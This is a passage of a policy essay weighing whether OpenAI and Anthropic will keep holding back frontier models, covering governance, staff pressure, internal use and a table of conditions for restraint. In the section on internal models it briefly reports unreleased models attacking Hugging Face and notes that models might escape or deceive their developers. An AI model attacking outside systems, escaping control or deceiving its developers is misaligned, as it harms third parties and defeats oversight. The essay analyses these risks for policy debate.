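The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and kept roughly 240 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, each founder's remaining shares were worth about $20 billion. A 5.25 percent fall in the share price, the average for product delays in Hendricks and Singhal's study, would cost each of them about $1 billion. The voting rules don't remove this incentive, though the founders may not care much about the difference between $19 billion and $20 billion.

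OpenAI has a different structure with a similar aim. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and has had the power to remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors must put the company's mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. The foundation initially held about 26 percent of the company. New share sales dilute that stake, but the foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the stake's size.

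A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The dispute wasn't clearly about safety, but any director who considers overruling a popular chief executive will remember it.

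### Pressure from employees

Employees rarely decided the outcome in the earlier cases. At Amazon, they supported a shareholder proposal to limit sales of facial recognition to governments, but it failed. AI researchers have more leverage because there are few of them and rivals would hire them immediately.

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in late November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the company or stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

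Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, with that many separate sources, the debate is unlikely to be made up. The 2023 dispute shows that staff can force a company to change course within days, although they used their power then to keep the chief executive. Employees also own shares, so a long delay would cost them money too. Public trading may weaken this financial incentive, because employees who can sell their shares have less to lose by resigning.

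### Models that stay at work inside the company

When a company stops selling tampons or cigarettes, those products can't hurt anyone new, but an AI model that a company withholds can still write software, run experiments and connect to other computers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased.

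Withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model that might escape or deceive its developers, because that danger starts during training. According to Business Today, researchers have warned that internal testing and use also carry risks.

Internal use also reduces what a developer loses by withholding a model. A developer that keeps its best model to itself loses sales, but its engineers still benefit from using it, and their work may bring the next model sooner. The developer could also sell the model's results without selling the model. Mills describes a proposal to give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Johnson & Johnson had no such use for the capsules it recalled. The benefits of internal use make restraint towards customers more likely to last, but that restraint is also weaker evidence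 that a company would stop using something dangerous.

Keeping models internal would also widen the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can check. Once a model is released, customers and independent researchers find faults that the company missed. If only employees use a model, fewer people can notice its faults, and most of them have signed confidentiality agreements.

The Commerce Department's June order went further than the limits the companies usually set for themselves. It covered foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff, so it limited internal use as well as sales. Among the voluntary steps, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's 14-day research wait come closest to the order, but both are short.

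### The conditions side by side

The confidence levels in this table indicate how likely each entry is to be right. They don't measure how strongly the condition favours restraint.

| Condition | Historical cases | Confidence | OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible, traceable harm** | Usually present, and firms mostly acted sooner when tracing was easy | Medium | Present for attacks by their own agents and some injuries to users; mostly absent for misuse by customers | Medium |
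| **Small share of revenue** | At most about 11 percent | High | Small for a delay of weeks; most of the business for a permanent stop | High |
| **Legal threat** | Strong for Rely and CFCs; weak for the Pentium, CVS and facial recognition | High | Liability has large gaps; the government can block a model, but unpredictably | Medium |
| **Way back to market** | Present for Tylenol and the Pentium; absent for Rely and Vioxx | High | Present for misuse; possibly absent for models nobody can control | Low |
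| **Rivals that also hold back** | Rare, except under the CFC treaty and among the big facial recognition firms | High | Brief restricted releases at Google; no matching pauses | High |
| **Decision-makers free to accept a loss** | Managers mostly had support or enough authority | Medium | Strong protection from shareholders; little evidence that boards would overrule managers | Medium |
| **Withholding ends the use** | Yes, apart from goods already sold and facial recognition kept for other uses | High | No, staff can keep using the model | High |

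The lowest confidence is in whether a fix exists, because even the companies' own researchers disagree about it.

### Why restraint might last

The best reason to expect more restraint is that OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back in 2026 when they could have carried on. They did so while Google was releasing new models and each was trying to raise money. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and Anthropic did not start training in November, so competition does not always outweigh caution.

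Several conditions are also becoming more favorable to restraint. Anthropic has raised enough money to survive a delay, and its public shareholders can't remove the people who order one. The companies now have customers, market value and a reputation to protect, which they mostly lacked in 2022. Governments have shown that they will take a model off the market, so a company that holds back voluntarily may avoid a worse interruption. Employees who are hard to replace want more caution. A company that withholds a model also keeps part of the model's value, because its staff can still use it.

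Norms could also change. Korzekwa thought the world would be much safer if people saw building AI in defiance of regulations the way they see building an illegal nuclear reactor. That norm is still far off, but the leaders of both companies have now publicly called for limits on their own companies. Each pause also makes the next one easier to explain to investors.

### Why it might not

Every delay so far has been fairly cheap, because each ended within a few months, the company found a fix it considered good enough, and older models stayed on sale throughout. The firms in the historical cases behaved similarly when the cost was low, so the record of 2026 mostly confirms that companies will accept small losses. Holding back a model that nobody could make safe would mean a much larger loss. Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals would be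 selling something better.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but thinks they come second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale went ahead two months later. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company that chooses them and can remove them. Bank supervisors have power because the state requires them to be there. Evaluators without state backing may hope for a job at the company they are supposed to check, where entry-level pay is around $400,000.

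Good intentions might also make this worse. Executives who believe they are more careful than their rivals have a ready reason to keep going, because stopping would give the lead to someone less careful. Grace lists this argument among the objections to slowing down. The argument can justify almost any release, and it becomes more persuasive as the technology looks more dangerous.

The growing value of using models internally adds to the problem. A company could withhold every new model from customers, get credit for restraint, and still develop the systems its employees fear most. The public would see longer and longer release delays while the danger grew.

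If a company that had already lost its lead delayed a model for longer than the profitable months that follow a release, that would be good evidence against this pessimistic view. The evidence would be stronger if staff also had to stop using the model. No frontier AI developer has yet accepted such a delay.
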